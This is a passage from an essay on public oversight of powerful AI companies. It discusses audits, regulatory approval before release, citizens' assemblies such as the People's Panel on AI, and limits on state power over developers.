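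Charities and unions often see a law only once officials have drafted it. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study thought the stage before any proposal exists might be the most important, because it determines the form of the law. Governments could invite people from outside the industry to take part at that stage, and pay the costs of those who can't afford to. More consultation takes more time, which is a drawback when models improve every few months. Wei and colleagues call their list of remedies preliminary, and none has a record of preventing capture in AI.

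### Audits, approval and citizens' assemblies

A mandatory audit checks whether a company has done what it said it would do. Auditors can confirm that a test took place and that someone with authority read the result, without having to judge why the chief executive wanted to release the model. The weakness is that the company pays the auditor. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. AI auditors would need a public register, limits on other business with the same client, and penalties for negligence. Even an honest audit gives little protection if the company's plan accepts a high risk.

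Requiring outside approval before release takes the decision about acceptable risk away from the company, so it is the most direct safeguard against a leader who puts little value on human survival. Approval can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved in two crashes, which killed 346 people. An approval rule for AI would also have to cover large training runs and use by the company's own staff.

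A regulator adds more protection when its mistakes are independent of the company's. Suppose, for illustration, that a company and a regulator each approve a dangerous model 20% of the time, and both must approve a release. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of dangerous models get through. If the regulator only reads the company's test results, both will tend to miss the same dangers, and the figure could be close to 20%. Requiring both approvals also holds back safe models. If each wrongly blocks 20% of safe models, again independently, the public will lose or wait for 36% of them.

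A citizens' assembly is one way to find out how much risk of extinction the public would accept, which neither auditors nor regulators can say. Organisers choose members by lottery to roughly match the population, give them time to question experts on different sides, and ask them for recommendations.

In the week of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the British campaign group Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI, a group of eleven people who attended public events about AI in London and then wrote recommendations. They wanted a global body to govern AI, a British system that gave citizens a central role in decisions, and help for workers to adapt. Eleven people can't represent a country, and the government had no duty to answer them. But their recommendations suggest that people who spend a week learning about AI can care about both global control and present jobs.

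Another experiment affected a product more directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The public's rules overlapped by about half with those Anthropic was using. Anthropic trained a test model on the public's rules and later added one of them, about people with disabilities, to the rules for Claude. Participants voted on many short statements without the long discussion of an assembly, and Anthropic chose what to keep.

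An assembly's influence depends on what governments and voters do with its recommendations. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion in many circumstances, and voters removed the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. The convention's members rated the government's response about three out of ten. An assembly on superintelligence would also need members from many countries.

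### When the state holds the power

Stronger public control could simply move power to officials whose views are no better known. Few voters could say what Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, thinks about humanity's long-term survival. An official can also be reckless for ordinary reasons, such as wanting to beat China or win an election. A future government could punish a developer for being too careful, using the kind of power that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

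This is a serious objection, but it is a reason to limit officials' power as well as companies'. Voters can remove a president and judges can overturn an unlawful order, but the public cannot remove the founder of a private company or overturn the founder's decisions. These remedies are slow, and judges often defer to the government when it invokes national security. An approval law should therefore give the regulator a narrow duty, require it to publish its reasons with only the dangerous details removed, and let companies and members of the public challenge its decisions in court.

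The regulator should be able to stop a release but not to order one. A company could then refuse to release a model it considered too dangerous, even if the government wanted it released, and the government could block a reckless company. If both accepted the risk, the public would depend on employees and outside evaluators who were free to say what they had seen.
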